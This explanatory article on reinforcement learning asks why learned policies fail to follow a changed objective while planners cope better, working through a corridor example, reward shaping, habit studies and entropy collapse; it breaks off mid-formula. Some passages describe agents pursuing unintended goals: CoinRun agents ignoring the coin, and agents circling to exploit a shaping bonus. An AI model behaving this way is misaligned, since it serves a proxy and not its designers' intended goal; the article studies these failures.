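# Changing the objective of a trained agent: why learned policies struggle and how planning copes

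## What a trained agent stores: policy, value function and model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a stretch of road, and receives a number after each action. Over many attempts, it increasingly chooses actions that lead to high numbers. The numbers represent an objective, which is what someone wants the agent to achieve.

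An agent's objective can change after training, as when a passenger names another destination or a warehouse manager starts to worry more about breakages than about speed. An agent trained only on the earlier objective will usually behave as before. To address this, researchers have proposed giving the agent its goal as an input, storing values in a form that allows quick recalculation, or having the agent predict the results of its actions each time it chooses one. How well any of these works depends largely on what the agent has stored when the objective changes.

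### States, rewards and returns

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, time is divided into steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The transition from one state to the next can involve chance, so p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's battery limits where it can go, the state must include the battery's charge as well as the robot's position.

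The reward function is the rule that fixes the number at each step. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted sum is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ is the reward for the one after that, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 maximises only the next reward, and a γ closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight. When the return depends partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes.

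Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. One can use the framework without accepting this hypothesis. Many objectives are given to an agent as a sentence or a destination, and a person or program then has to turn them into numbers.

Researchers also disagree about where the reward function belongs. Sutton and Barto place it outside the agent, in the environment, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this a philosophical mistake because real-world experiences do not come with reward values attached, and in practice the designers supply them. The post's view seems more natural for questions about changing objectives, since the objective can change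 while the environment stays the same, as when a customer wants the parcel delivered somewhere else but the walls and doors have not moved.

### Two rooms and a corridor

A delivery robot stands in one of five cells in a row, c1 to c5, and can move one cell left or right. Room L lies to the left of c1 and room R to the right of c5. Entering L gives a reward of 4 and entering R gives a reward of 2, and either one ends the episode (a single run of the task). Every other move gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and moves never fail.

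From c1, a left move takes the robot into room L, for a return of 4. From c2, the robot needs one extra move, which gives no reward and delays the 4 by one step, so the return is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Multiplying by 0.9 again for each further cell gives 3.24 at c3, 2.916 at c4, and 2.6244 at c5, which rounds to 2.624.

Going left is best from every cell, even for a robot that starts near room R. Cell c5 is the most favourable for going right, because R is one move away and gives a reward of 2, and it is also the least favourable for heading to L. Going left from c5 is still worth more, at 2.624 compared with 2.

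The discount factor is as much a part of the objective as the two rewards are, and the result at c5 depends heavily on it. With γ = 0.8, the long walk to L would be worth only 4 × 0.8⁴, about 1.638, and a robot at c5 should turn right.

### Which of these depend on the reward

A policy maps what the agent observes to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. The best policy for the corridor has five entries, all "left". These entries depend on the reward function, since different rewards could make other entries best, but the policy doesn't contain the rewards themselves. Rewards of 40 in room L and 20 in room R lead to the same five entries, as does any reward in R below 2.624 if the reward in L is still 4. Someone who inspected the policy therefore could not work out the reward in either room.

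A value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state, for one reward function and one policy. The five numbers above are the values of always going left. For a robot that tosses a coin at every step in the same corridor, with the same rewards, the values from c1 to c5 are 2.901, 2.002, 1.548, 1.438 and 1.647, so c3 is worth less than half as much as it is under the always-left policy. Sutton and Barto give a larger example, a five-by-five grid with the same discount factor, in which the best cell is worth 8.8 to an agent that moves at random and 24.4 to one that moves optimally.

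Values also depend on the reward function, but only on the rewards that the policy leads to. A robot that always goes left never enters R, so changing the reward there wouldn't change its values.

An action value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy after that. For the best policy in the corridor the action values are:

| Cell | Left | Right |
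|---|---|---|
| c1 | 4 | 3.24 |
| c2 | 3.6 | 2.916 |
| c3 | 3.24 | 2.624 |
| c4 | 2.916 | 2.362 |
| c5 | 2.624 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, the 2.362 at c4 is the value of stepping right to c5, turning round, and walking all the way back to L (0.9 × 2.6244). Continuing into room R instead would be worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Room R's reward of 2 appears in only one of the ten entries, the one for moving right from c5.

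Action values are convenient because an agent can choose the action with the highest value in its current state without predicting where each action leads. They in effect store the results of looking ahead, all of which assume a particular reward function.

A model, often called a world model, predicts what follows from an action. For the corridor, a one-step model has ten entries, such as "left from c3 leads to c2" and "right from c5 leads to room R". The numbers 4 and 2 do not appear in it, and it does not depend on the reward function. It also does not assume a policy, because the action is one of its inputs.

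An agent can learn such a model by counting, the simplest of the methods that Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) survey in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The estimated probability of reaching s′ is the number of times s′ followed action a in state s, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. If the robot's wheels sometimes slipped, so that eighteen of twenty left moves from c3 reached c2 and the other two left it in c3, the model's entries would be 0.9 and 0.1. These entries would be the same whatever the robot had to deliver and wherever it had to go.

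Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically part of the model too, but set it aside because it is usually easier to learn. Separating the two is useful because a change of objective can leave predictions of the next state valid even though it invalidates predictions of the next reward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes the same distinction in the training data. Each example for training a policy includes the task, while the examples for training a dynamics model omit it, on the assumption that what happens next does not depend directly on the task once the action is known.

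That independence has limits. To predict many steps ahead, an agent has to assume something about its later actions, so its predictions depend on a policy. Successor features, which store long-run predictions without the reward, have the same dependence. A learned model's accuracy also depends on the agent's experience. The reward does not change the true transitions, but it can affect which ones the agent experiences and therefore how well it learns them. A robot that has had room L as its goal since its first day may have hardly any counts for the far end of the corridor.

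### Learning an answer or working one out

Model-free learning produces a policy directly from experience, without predicting where actions lead. Suppose the robot uses a model-free method called Q-learning and starts with all ten action values in the table above at zero. After each move it computes a target, which is the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the larger entry for the cell it has reached. It then shifts the entry for the move it made part of the way towards that target, say half. The first time it enters L from c1, the target is 4 and the entry rises from 0 to 2. The next time it steps from c2 to c1, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the entry for going left from c2 rises to 0.9. Over many episodes the reward affects entries further back along the corridor, one cell at a time, and if the robot keeps trying both moves everywhere, the entries settle at the figures in the table.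 The policy is then to take the move with the larger value in each row. Other model-free methods adjust the policy itself, making an action more likely when high returns have followed it. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table.

Planning computes an action when the agent needs it. A planning robot at c5 has the one-step model and the reward function, and needs no stored values. It uses the model to simulate the sequences of moves available to it. Moving right enters R after one step, for a score of 2. Moving left five times enters L, for a score of 4 × 0.9⁴ = 2.624. The robot therefore takes one step left, discards the calculation, and plans again from c4. Engineers call this routine model predictive control. Zhu describes it as solving the problem over a limited number of steps ahead (the horizon), carrying out only the first action, and repeating with updated information.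 Five steps with two moves each make at most 32 sequences, few enough to score them all, but realistic problems need a more efficient search.

*Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) calls model-free learning "amortized" and planning "direct". In model-free learning, most of the computation happens during training, and afterwards a network maps each observation to an action or a value in a single pass. A planning agent instead optimises over its actions again at every time step. Amortising makes decisions fast, but what the network learns is specific to the reward function used in training.

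Besides computing time, planning requires a way to score futures that have not happened. A model-free learner gets its rewards along with its experience, so it doesn't need to score situations that never came up. But as *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out, imagined futures come without rewards. A planner therefore needs a reward function it can apply to them, a utility function (a rule that ranks whole outcomes by a number), or a learned approximation to one. Two numbers are enough in the corridor, but scoring outcomes is much harder for a goal like "tidy the kitchen the way I like it".

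Many real systems do some of each. Moerland and colleagues sort methods by whether they use a model and whether they store a "global" solution, meaning a policy or value function that covers all states. Pure planning uses a model and keeps only a local solution for states near the current one. Model-free learning stores a global solution and uses no model. They use "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that have both, though others apply "model-based" to any method that uses a model. Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which searches ahead using the rules of the game and also relies on a learned policy and value function. In a mixed system, only some of the stored parts depend on the old reward, so calling it a planner isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a new objective.

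The idea that planners adapt more easily to a new objective is older than most of these systems. The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) illustrates it with an automated taxi. If the taxi uses fixed rules to choose actions from what it perceives, its rules about when to turn and when to go straight work for only one destination, and a designer has to replace them all to send it somewhere else. A goal-based taxi, which works out where its actions would lead, needs only the new destination.

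Their rule-following taxi gets its rules from a programmer and has no way to receive a destination. A learned policy gets its rules from training, and it can also take the task as an input, as in Zhu's definition of a policy. However, people commonly apply the argument to reinforcement learning with little change, claiming without qualification that learned policies cannot follow a changed objective and planners can.

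## What counts as a change of objective

Whether that claim holds depends on which changes it covers. Researchers who study transfer, in which an agent reuses on one task what it learned on another, have a standard definition. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) groups together all Markov decision processes that share the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Each reward function defines one task in the group, and a change of objective replaces one reward function with another. In the corridor, only the rewards changed, while the cells and the moves between them stayed the same.

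Most of the theory holds the discount factor γ constant. This is partly for convenience, since a customer who has grown less patient does want something different.

### Kinds of change

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a step as a weighted sum:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature, such as the number of parcels delivered or glasses broken in that step, and its weight w is the value of one unit of that feature. The simplest change of objective keeps the same features and changes their weights. For example, an animal values water more when it is thirsty, and a producer's goods change in price while its production line stays the same. The warehouse manager who starts to worry more about breakages than about speed is another example, provided that breakages were already a feature.

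A new goal state moves the reward to a different place. If the delivery robot now has to stop at c3, that cell, which used to give no reward, becomes the only one that does. For an agent with one feature per cell, this too is just a change of weights, since the weight on c3 rises from zero. But an agent that tracked only entries into rooms L and R has no feature for c3 to put a weight on.

An added constraint rules something out, whereas a penalty can be outweighed by a large enough reward. Suppose the floor in c2 is wet and the manager gives the robot a penalty of 1 each time it enters. From c5 the robot should now go to room R, but from c3 it should still cross the wet floor, because L is worth 3.24 − 1 = 2.24 and R only 1.62. A penalty above 1.62 keeps the robot out of c2 from every cell to the right. If someone then raises the reward in L enough, crossing becomes worthwhile again, unless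 a rule forbids entering c2 outright.

Reversing the sign of the rewards means the agent should avoid what it used to seek. If entering L gives a reward of −4 and entering R gives −2, the robot does best by moving back and forth in the corridor forever, for a return of 0. Swapping every "left" in the old policy for "right" would not achieve this, because the robot would enter R and receive −2.

The hardest case is an objective that depends on something the agent has never represented. For example, people may be sleeping beside c4, so the robot should keep away from it at night. The corridor's states don't include the time of day, so no reward function over them can express this objective. Someone has to add the hour to the state first, which strictly goes beyond the definition above.

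### Changed surroundings and unfamiliar inputs

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) uses a smart thermostat to distinguish a change of objective from a change in dynamics (the transition probabilities). If a thermostat that learned to hold a home at 22°C must now hold it at 18°C, its reward function has changed. Moving it to an office that must also be held at 22°C leaves the reward function the same but changes the dynamics, because the office heats and cools differently.

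A change in the environment and a change of objective can require the same behaviour. Whether someone locks the door between c2 and c3 or merely forbids the robot to use it, a robot at c3 should go right. Giving a planner new rewards would fix the problem only in the case of the ban, where the model is still correct but the rewards are out of date. Locking the door leaves the rewards correct but makes the model's entry "left from c3 leads to c2" wrong.

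Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem from changes in the rewards or transitions. Repainting the walls changes neither, but a policy that works from camera images may start bumping into things. A new objective can also lead to unfamiliar inputs, because a robot with a new destination travels through places it rarely saw in training.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

An agent can also remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, even though its reward function never changed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It can happen when the same behaviour achieves two goals throughout training but no longer achieves both afterwards.

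Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right had brought the same reward as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

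Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. An agent trained without any such levels still missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on it.

Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's policy and value function separately. Over 950 images from the game, the value function gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The value function had learned to favour the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so inspecting the value function would have been misleading about what the policy would do.

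CoinRun's reward function stayed the same when the coin moved, so the experiment did not test a change of objective, although it is often cited in discussions of the subject. An agent that had properly learned to fetch coins would have passed, but could still fail if its user then wanted it to leave them alone. If someone changed the objective to reaching the end wall, the agent that ignores coins would do well immediately without adapting.

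*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the conditions for this failure more precise. It uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals can't be told apart by behaviour in training but can be outside it, and proves that training in an environment with this ambiguity may produce goal misgeneralisation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then has an average return at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average, it can stop at this one whenever α ≤ ε.

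In one set of experiments, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Standard training on randomly generated mazes produced mice that went to the corner regardless, unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. In another game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% from CoinRun isn't a general threshold. Other training methods chose levels by regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those mazes. In the corner game, this worked even when only 1% of the generated mazes had the cheese elsewhere. But regret is hard to estimate, and because of this, one of these methods did worse than standard training in a third game, about keys and chests.

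Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a real change of objective, because most of their agents trained on two goals in succession. An agent might first learn to reach a black diamond in a maze and then a red cross. They then placed each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. By giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

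Retraining on a second goal added to the agents' preferences from the first stage without erasing them, even preferences for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. The evidence comes from mazes, one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Details may well vary, since these agents generally gave shape more weight than colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

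### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to a reward function require no change in behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy remains best. Adding a constant to every step's reward also preserves the best policy in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same amount. But it can change the best policy in the corridor, where entering a room ends the episode. With an extra 1 per step, pacing forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while entering L from c1 would be worth only 5.

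Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much less obvious kind of harmless change. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then add the following to the reward for every step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Designers use such additions, known as reward shaping, to speed up learning. If the potential rises towards the goal, the agent gets some reward for progress long before it arrives.

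The additions cancel when the agent sums them over an episode. Starting from s₀, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later steps cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and the last term. In an endless task with bounded potentials, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. In a task that ends, the designer can make it zero by giving the final states a potential of 0. The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's value in a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

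In the corridor, suppose the potentials are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for c1 to c5, and 0 for both rooms. A robot that walks from c3 to L receives additions of 0.7, 0.6 and −4, whose discounted sum is 0.7 + 0.54 − 3.24 = −2. On the way to R it receives −1.1, −1 and 0, whose discounted sum is also −2. The return for going left drops from 3.24 to 1.24 and the return for going right from 1.62 to −0.38, so the gap between them doesn't change. The reward for entering L is now 0, because the addition of −4 cancels the original 4, but left is still the best move in every cell.

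A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for each move and receives 100 at its goal, with no discounting. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus came from a potential, the move back would cancel it. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

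Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation may change the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. With that knowledge, one can identify many more changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged, such as a small increase in the reward for room R. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all transformations that preserve optimal policies.

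### A bound for small changes

When a change does alter the best policy, an agent that keeps its old one loses something, but a small change in reward limits the loss. Let e be the largest amount by which the old and new rewards differ at any step. If an agent follows the same policy under both, the two returns differ by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

Now compare the old best policy with the new one. Moving from the new rewards to the old ones lowers the new policy's value by at most e/(1 − γ). Under the old rewards, the old policy is at least as good as the new one. Moving back to the new rewards lowers the old policy's value by at most another e/(1 − γ). Keeping the old policy therefore costs at most

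2e/(1 − γ)

Barreto and colleagues obtained the same expression in 2018 as part of a more general bound, which also covers agents that combine several old policies. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the expression equals 0.02/0.01 = 2. If no step can give a reward above 1, the largest possible return is 100, so a loss of 2 is small by comparison.

The loss can reach the bound. Suppose a robot chooses once between two machines that each give a reward of 0.5 per step forever, and it has learned to pick the first. The first machine's reward then falls to 0.49 and the second's rises to 0.51. Each reward has changed by only 0.01, but the robot now loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 2 when γ = 0.99 and 20 when γ = 0.999.

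### Cutting the pay in room L

Suppose that the reward for entering room L falls from 4 to 1, while R still pays 2 and γ is 0.9. Going right is now best everywhere, even from c1, where L is one move away and R is five. A robot that still follows its old policy gets the returns in the second column:

| Starting cell | Old policy: always left | New best policy: always right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
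| c1 | 1 | 1.312 | 0.312 |
| c2 | 0.9 | 1.458 | 0.558 |
| c3 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| c4 | 0.729 | 1.8 | 1.071 |
| c5 | 0.656 | 2 | 1.344 |
| Average | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The best action has flipped in all five cells, and the old policy earns, on average, half of what is possible. The bound is of little use here because it allows a loss of 2 × 3/0.1 = 60. It accounts for the possibility that the difference of 3 recurs at every step, but a robot in the corridor enters a room only once.

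The best action changes at a different reward in each cell. As the reward in L falls from 4, right first becomes the better move at c5, when the reward reaches about 3.05. The same change happens at c4 when the reward is about 2.47, at c3 when it is 2, at c2 when it is 1.62 and at c1 when it is about 1.31. Cutting the reward from 4 to 3.05 therefore leaves the best policy as it was, but cutting it to 3.04 changes it. At 3.04, a robot at c5 that still went left would lose less than 0.01.

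The size of a change in reward is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent's behaviour should change. Raising the reward in L from 4 to 400 would not alter any action. The shaping example took 4 off the reward for entering L and also altered no action, because it lowered the returns of both routes equally. The smaller cut of 3 reversed every move because it lowered only the return for going left.

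## Why a policy trained for one objective does not follow a new one

A robot that keeps walking left after the pay in room L has dropped is following a policy that used to be the best one. The usual explanation of why it carries on, and why retraining it can take so long, has four premises:

1. An ordinary policy has no input or part that holds the objective, so announcing a new one changes nothing.
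2. The best action depends on the objective in many states, so the old behaviour is often wrong.
3. Training keeps what served the old objective and lets other distinctions, skills and exploration go.
4. The agent therefore needs new experience, and its old policy is bad at gathering it.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the agent will often do badly right after the objective changes. Premises 3 and 4 concern how long it will keep doing badly once training resumes, and they have many more exceptions.

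### No place for the objective

The corridor robot's policy takes the robot's position as its only input. If the manager announces that room L now gives a reward of 1, all five entries remain "left". Any policy whose observations leave out the objective has this problem, though a designer can avoid it by supplying the goal as an extra input. The announcement doesn't change stored action values either. The value of 4 for moving left from c1 summarises past rewards, and Q-learning changes it only after the robot has entered L again and received 1.

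Psychologists have studied a similar failure in animals since the early 1980s, when Adams and Dickinson tested whether rats go on working for food they no longer want. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard test, called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. With the lever removed, the experimenter then pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike them. Control rats get the pellets and the injection on different days and still like the pellets. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it produces nothing.

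The test has to withhold the pellets because a rat that pressed the lever and got a pellet it now dislikes could learn from the taste to press less, much as a Q-learning agent would. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less than the controls only if it connects the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their current value.

After moderate training, rats press less than the controls. After extended training they typically press just as much as the controls, even though they would refuse the pellet. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, explain the difference in terms of reinforcement learning. In their account, habits come from stored action values, which change only gradually with experience. Goal-directed behaviour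 comes from a model and a reward function, so it can change as soon as the rat has learned that pellets are unpleasant.

The amount of training needed to form a habit varies widely. Bouton reports that habits can form after about 360 rewarded presses when the lever is available throughout a session. But in one of his laboratory's experiments, rats that could earn pellets only during 30-second tones were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. Only about half of those tones had brought a pellet. When every tone brought one, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Dickinson had earlier argued that the amount of training matters less than whether the animal still experiences a link between how much it presses and how much it gets. An animal that always presses at the same rate never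 finds out what pressing less would bring, and an agent that has stopped trying other actions similarly doesn't learn what they would bring.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The last stage of training lasted two days for some mice and seven for the rest. Before each test, a mouse could drink its fill of either the flavour it had worked for or another one. The two-day mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while the seven-day mice pressed about as much in both cases. In a second test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the clock. The seven-day mice pressed more and got fewer drinks.

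Suppressing activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, made overtrained mice sensitive to both changes, so they had evidently kept the ability to act on what they wanted. Bouton also reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can turn a habit back into goal-directed behaviour. An overtrained animal can therefore still fall back on another way of choosing, which a table of five "left"s lacks, so the animal experiments, if anything, understate the problem for an ordinary policy.

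The findings are also less consistent than summaries usually suggest. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats responded to devaluation after 16 sessions and ignored it after 31, as expected, but also ignored it after only 2 or 8. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, overtrained mice kept pressing the lever for devalued food, but their licking and their checks for food remained sensitive to its value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits in people in the laboratory. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that some apparent human habits arise because the procedure never made the reward unattractive. Premise 1 doesn't depend on these findings, because it follows from what a policy takes as input.

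### How many actions have to change

Suppose a robot on a warehouse floor of 10 by 10 cells has learned to reach the north-west corner and must now go to the north-east corner. Many shortest routes lead to the old corner, and the robot may have learned any of them. If it learned to go north until it meets the wall and then west, its action is still right in the 90 cells below the top row, because going north also brings it closer to the new corner. If it learned to go west first and then north, its action is still right in only 9 cells, the ones along the west wall below the corner.

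Both policies were equally good for the old objective, so the rewards did not favor the more reusable one during training. But even the robot that is right in 90 cells reaches the new corner only if it starts in the column directly below that corner. From any other column, it turns the wrong way at the wall. A single wrong action where two routes divide can ruin the result, so Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. The number of wrong actions matters more for retraining, since one robot must relearn nine actions and the other ninety.

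### What training discards

A policy can do well on one objective while ignoring anything that doesn't affect its return, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right and mostly ignored the coin.

Training also tends to narrow the range of actions an agent tries. Researchers measure this range by the policy's entropy. For action probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If a robot goes left or right with equal probability, the entropy of its choice is ln 2, or about 0.693. If it goes left with probability 0.99, the entropy is only 0.056.

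*ENVS* (2026), which is about agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives a formula for how entropy changes in a single small update. It applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly:

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln π(a), A(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and η is the size of the update. A(a) is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The covariance is averaged over the states the agent visits. When the more likely actions are also the better ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The next update then uses experience from this narrower policy and may narrow it further.

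Developers of language-model agents often see this happen. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in this condition as resistant to further updates from its training data. *Long-MDR* (2026) notes that entropy also falls naturally as a policy improves, so it diagnoses a collapse only when a sustained fall coincides with a plateau in reward. It then restores an earlier copy of the agent and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

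The objective did not change in these language-model runs, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when it does. Meier and Mujika (2022) trained agents on long series of different reward functions in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*. They note that a policy can become so deterministic by the end of training on one reward that it learns the next slowly or not at all.

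Besides exploring less, a neural network can lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) summarises findings by Dohare and colleagues (2024) and others that an agent's internal representations become less varied as training goes on and the gradients that drive its learning deteriorate, so it adapts less well later. *AltNet* (2025) lists inactive neurons and growing weights among the things that tend to accompany the loss, but says that the precise cause is unknown.

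Long training does not fully explain why networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that the loss was most pronounced early in training. The loss is not always permanent, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the network's effective learning rate again can restore much of its ability to learn new features. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that blending one task into the next largely prevents the problem. Users usually change their minds abruptly, but a developer retraining an agent can still phase in the new task.

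*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained on one task can fail to learn a second yet do much better on a third. The experiments used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. Starting from scratch, both algorithms learned the push-wall task almost perfectly within 3 million steps. Networks that had first learned the sweep-into task failed completely at push-wall with both algorithms, but then did much better at closing a window. This is hard to explain by a general loss of plasticity, which should make a network worse at learning any new task. Four published remedies for plasticity loss still left the success rate on push-wall far below what a new network achieved.

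Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments in which an agent learned two tasks in succession, covering 39 pairs of tasks with both PPO and SAC and ten random seeds. The harm from earlier training depended on the pair, the order and the algorithm. It was generally worse with PPO than with SAC, and with SAC, tasks that involved a plate rarely harmed the learning of other tasks or were harmed by them. A new network could learn every task, so in the bad cases the earlier training was worse than none. To avoid this harm, *Reset & Distill* proposes resetting the networks before each new task, while a separate network copies the finished policies so that the agent keeps its old skills. Meta-World's tasks can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of a changed objective.

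### Gathering experience with the old policy

Suppose room R's reward rises from 2 to 10 while L's stays at 4. Going right is now best from every cell. But the robot has learned to go left, and it moves right with a probability of only 0.01 in each cell. Nobody has given it the new reward function, so it has to enter R to discover the change.

Room L and room R are equally far from c3. Every path from c3 to R therefore has a mirror image that leads to L, with each left and right move swapped. A path to R contains three more right moves than left moves, so it is less likely than its mirror image by a factor of (0.99/0.01)³ = 99³ = 970,299. Adding up all the paths gives the same ratio between the two rooms, and the robot eventually enters one or the other. The probability that it enters R is therefore

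1/(1 + 99³) = 1/970,300

An episode from c3 thus reaches R about once in a million. Small increases in exploration make a large difference:

| Probability of moving right | Average number of episodes from c3 per visit to R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 730 |
| 0.05 | 6,860 |
| 0.01 | 970,300 |

One visit isn't enough, because Q-learning propagates new information back one cell at a time. The later stages take fewer episodes, though, because at a probability of 0.01, a robot from c3 reaches c4 about once in 99 episodes, compared with about once in 9,800 for c5.

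The cut in room L's reward from 4 to 1 is much easier to discover. The robot enters L in almost every episode and immediately gets less than its action values predict. If it has the accurate table from its earlier training, the entries for going left start to shrink, and so do the others that depend on them. Eventually moving right from c5, with its stored value of 2, becomes the best option, and the robot heads for R without needing a lucky run of random moves. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger when something new has become valuable than when the reward for the old behaviour has fallen.

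A policy-gradient learner without such a table would have difficulty adapting even to the cut in L. If the robot moves right from c3, it will almost certainly turn round and end up in L anyway, for a return of about 0.66, whereas going straight to L gives 0.81. Accurate estimates would therefore favour moving left at c3 until the robot had learned to go right at c5 and then at c4. *ENVS* states that methods of this kind cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus. Its formula does allow a rise where the less likely action is better, but at first this happens only at c5, which the robot hardly ever visits.

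An agent can also explore more when it detects a change. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive a bound on the reward an agent loses while the best policy is changing. Each round contributes

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

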